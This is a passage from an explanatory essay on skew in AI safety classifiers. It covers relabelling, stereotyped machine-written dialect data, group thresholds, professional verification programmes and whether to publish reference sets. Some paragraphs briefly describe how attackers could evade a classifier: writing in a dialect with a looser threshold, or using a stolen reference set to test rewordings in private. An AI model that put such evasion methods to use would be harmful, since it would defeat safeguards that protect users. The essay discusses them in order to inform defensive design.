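A developer can guard against one-sided errors by giving annotators a mix of messages previously labelled harmful and harmless, without showing them the old labels. The annotators can then find abuse that outsiders missed and harmless messages that they mistook for insults.

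Professionals can help by answering factual questions about the examples. A virologist can tell whether a protocol is routine, and a penetration tester can tell whether a script is a standard tool. But neither can determine whether the developer's policy allows the request, and both have an interest in a looser policy, so it is better for the people responsible for the policy to assign the label. Relabelling also can't supply examples that nobody collected.

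### When machine-written dialect reproduces stereotypes

Using a language model to generate ten thousand harmless messages in a dialect costs very little, but the messages may resemble an outsider's impression of the dialect, especially if the model's training data contained little of it. Zhou and colleagues warn against using their own translation method in real applications, partly because GPT-3's training data probably included few varieties of AAE. They also note that models like GPT-3 sometimes produce toxic language, which could make some translated tweets more toxic than the originals.

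The instruction given to the model can also skew the set. A model told to write "in AAE" has to show the dialect in every message, so it will tend to overuse the best-known markers, whereas real speakers use some of them some of the time and switch styles with their audience. If the model is also told to make the message harmful, it has to choose a crime, and it may choose one that fits a stereotype of the dialect's speakers. This adds a new link between a group and a type of harm to the set, this time generated by the developer's own software.

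A classifier trained on such text may learn to accept the caricature but still flag messages from actual speakers. Testing won't reveal this if the same model wrote the test messages, because the classifier will recognise that model's writing patterns.

Some uses of generated text are much safer than others. In the trial by Zhou and colleagues, the classifier was still trained on tweets written by people, and GPT-3 affected only the labels. A developer could also start with messages written by speakers of the dialect and have a model vary the subject while keeping the grammar, or have it rewrite both the harmful and the harmless half of each pair so that dialect can't predict the label. Speakers would still need to read a sample and be allowed to reject anything nobody would say.

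### Different thresholds for different groups

If retraining is too slow, a developer could raise the threshold for the group that gets too many false flags. Whether this has a drawback depends on how the dialect affects the scores.

Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and most users' harmless messages average 0 and their harmful ones 4. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless messages and misses 4.7% of the harmful ones. In one case, writing in the dialect adds 0.5 to every score, and in the other, only to the scores of harmless messages. The second threshold is 0.5 higher than the first and applies only to dialect messages.

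| Effect of the dialect | Usual threshold: false flags | Usual threshold: missed harm | Higher threshold: false flags | Higher threshold: missed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises all scores | 3.4% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| Raises only harmless scores | 3.4% | 4.7% | 1.0% | 12.0% |

In the first case, the higher threshold gives dialect speakers the same error rates as everyone else. In the second, the classifier is worse at separating their harmful messages from their harmless ones, so equalizing the rate of false flags means missing 120 of every 1,000 harmful messages instead of 47. Dialect speakers on a social platform often talk to each other, so much of the missed abuse would reach the group that the change was meant to help. Auditors can distinguish the two cases by reporting both error rates. The image filter NSFW-T came closer to the first case with AAE and to the second with Chicano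 English.

The law is a serious obstacle to setting different thresholds for different groups if the groups are races. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores for different races on employment tests. That rule doesn't cover a chatbot's safety classifier, but it shows how lawmakers have treated the same idea in employment. European Union data protection law prohibits processing data that reveals racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies. A threshold based on the dialect of a message, without any record of the writer, is easier to defend, although a court might treat dialect as a stand-in for race.

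Group thresholds also raise practical objections. Automatic tools identify dialect poorly in short messages, so some speakers would get no benefit. An attacker who learned that one dialect had a looser threshold could write in it, or use a language model to translate into it. The developer would also have to explain to other users why the same request gets a different answer. A group threshold makes most sense as a temporary repair in the first case, while the developer collects the examples that would let one threshold work for everyone.

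### Verified access for professionals

Changing the data can't determine whether a request is dangerous when that depends on who sends it. Verifying users before granting access adds that information. Carter and Butchello (2026) propose a tiered access system in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. They argue that managing access makes misuse less likely and provides a foundation for overseeing how people use a tool.

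Anthropic has two such programmes. The Life Sciences Verification Program offers life scientists Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. It is also how they get access to Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The second programme is for security work and has three levels, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

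| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Examples of what applicants must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Identity, a description of the work, basic account security |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Organisations only | Accreditation or proof of past work, background checks, controlled devices |
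| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | All the security controls above and more, with a review involving the US government |

Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team Access responses. Ransom demands, mass destruction of data and other clearly harmful uses remain banned at every level. Members generally must let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse.

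OpenAI has a programme for security professionals, Trusted Access for Cyber. Its biology programme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is limited to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. In describing the biology programme, OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

The case for these programmes is that verifying identity provides evidence that a message cannot. A named company with signed authorisation for a test is far less likely to be a criminal than an anonymous account asking for the same exploit, and it has something to lose if it lies. Without verification, the developer has to apply the same rule to both, which either blocks the professional or helps the criminal.

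The first argument against verification is that it can harm the people who remain unverified. In the earlier example, five attackers and 5,000 harmless people ask about dangerous viruses, so the odds of danger are 1 to 1,000. If 3,000 of the harmless people and one attacker pass verification, the odds among the remaining 2,004 people are 4 to 2,000, or 1 to 500. The developer now has twice as much reason to block the students, patients and independent researchers in that group, even though they have not changed.

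This inference is accurate if the numbers are right, so it is not itself skew, but it can cause skew later if the developer gathers its harmless technical examples mainly from verified customers. The next reference set will then contain the language of companies and universities, and few harmless questions in the words of an amateur or freelancer.

For security work, an independent researcher can get Defense Access with a government identity document and a paid plan. But a one-person testing firm with no accreditation, membership or credited discovery in its own name can't get Red Team Access, because the alternative route for small firms requires two certified testers and at least a year in business. Testing clients' systems requires further approval.

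Location can count against an applicant too. The reasons for refusal in an earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* included an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to share its access. Under that version, Anthropic would also be more cautious with organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. These security concerns are reasonable, but a careful researcher cannot change the country's laws.

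Credentials are also weaker evidence of legitimate use than they seem, since everyone Anthropic banned over dual-use biology was a working scientist. An institution can confirm who its staff are and may still be wrong, or dishonest, about the purpose of their work. This is a reason to monitor verified users, which both Carter and Butchello's proposal and Anthropic's data retention allow.

On balance, verification is a good way to handle requests that a policy deliberately blocks, such as exploits and work on dangerous pathogens, but a bad way to deal with skew. Nobody should have to prove their identity because a filter wrongly flags commit hashes. Anthropic says that ordinary secure programming doesn't require its verification programme, and it warns approved members that permitted work may still be blocked. The classifier therefore needs correcting even for verified users.

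### Publishing the reference set or keeping it secret

Outsiders can check a correction properly only if they can see the examples. Because Waseem and Hovy's collection of tweets was public, researchers could trace the false link between football and abuse to it. They can't look for similar faults in the private data behind commercial moderation services.

The same access helps attackers. Someone with the full set could train a copy of the classifier, try thousands of rewordings against it in private, and send only the ones that passed. The developer would see none of the failed attempts that might otherwise reveal an attack. Releasing realistic requests for help with weapons is also dangerous, and sets taken from real conversations contain users' private words.

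Since the nineteenth century, cipher designers have held that a system should remain safe even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A developer can replace a stolen key in seconds, but a classifier has no equivalent fix, because its weaknesses are spread across the whole reference set and may survive retraining. The principle is still a useful warning against relying on secrecy, which can completely stop an honest auditor but only slows a determined attacker, who can learn a good deal from the product's refusals alone.

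Publishing only the harmless half is probably a reasonable compromise for dialect. Ordinary messages in AAE give an attacker very little, and publishing them lets speakers point out what is missing or false. It is riskier for technical subjects, because harmless examples written to closely resemble harmful ones show exactly which wording gets a request through. A developer could publish those examples after replacing them in a later version, but new versions usually keep much of the old set.

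How much developers publish should therefore depend on the subject of the examples. Insults and hate speech are already public, their harm doesn't depend on secret knowledge, and annotators' judgements about them most need outside criticism. Developers have little reason to withhold those examples once they have removed personal details. They have good reason to restrict examples about biological weapons and software exploits to vetted reviewers. Those reviewers should include people from the groups whose messages the classifier flags, because a panel made up only of security experts would recognise an attack but could easily mistake a harmless message for one.
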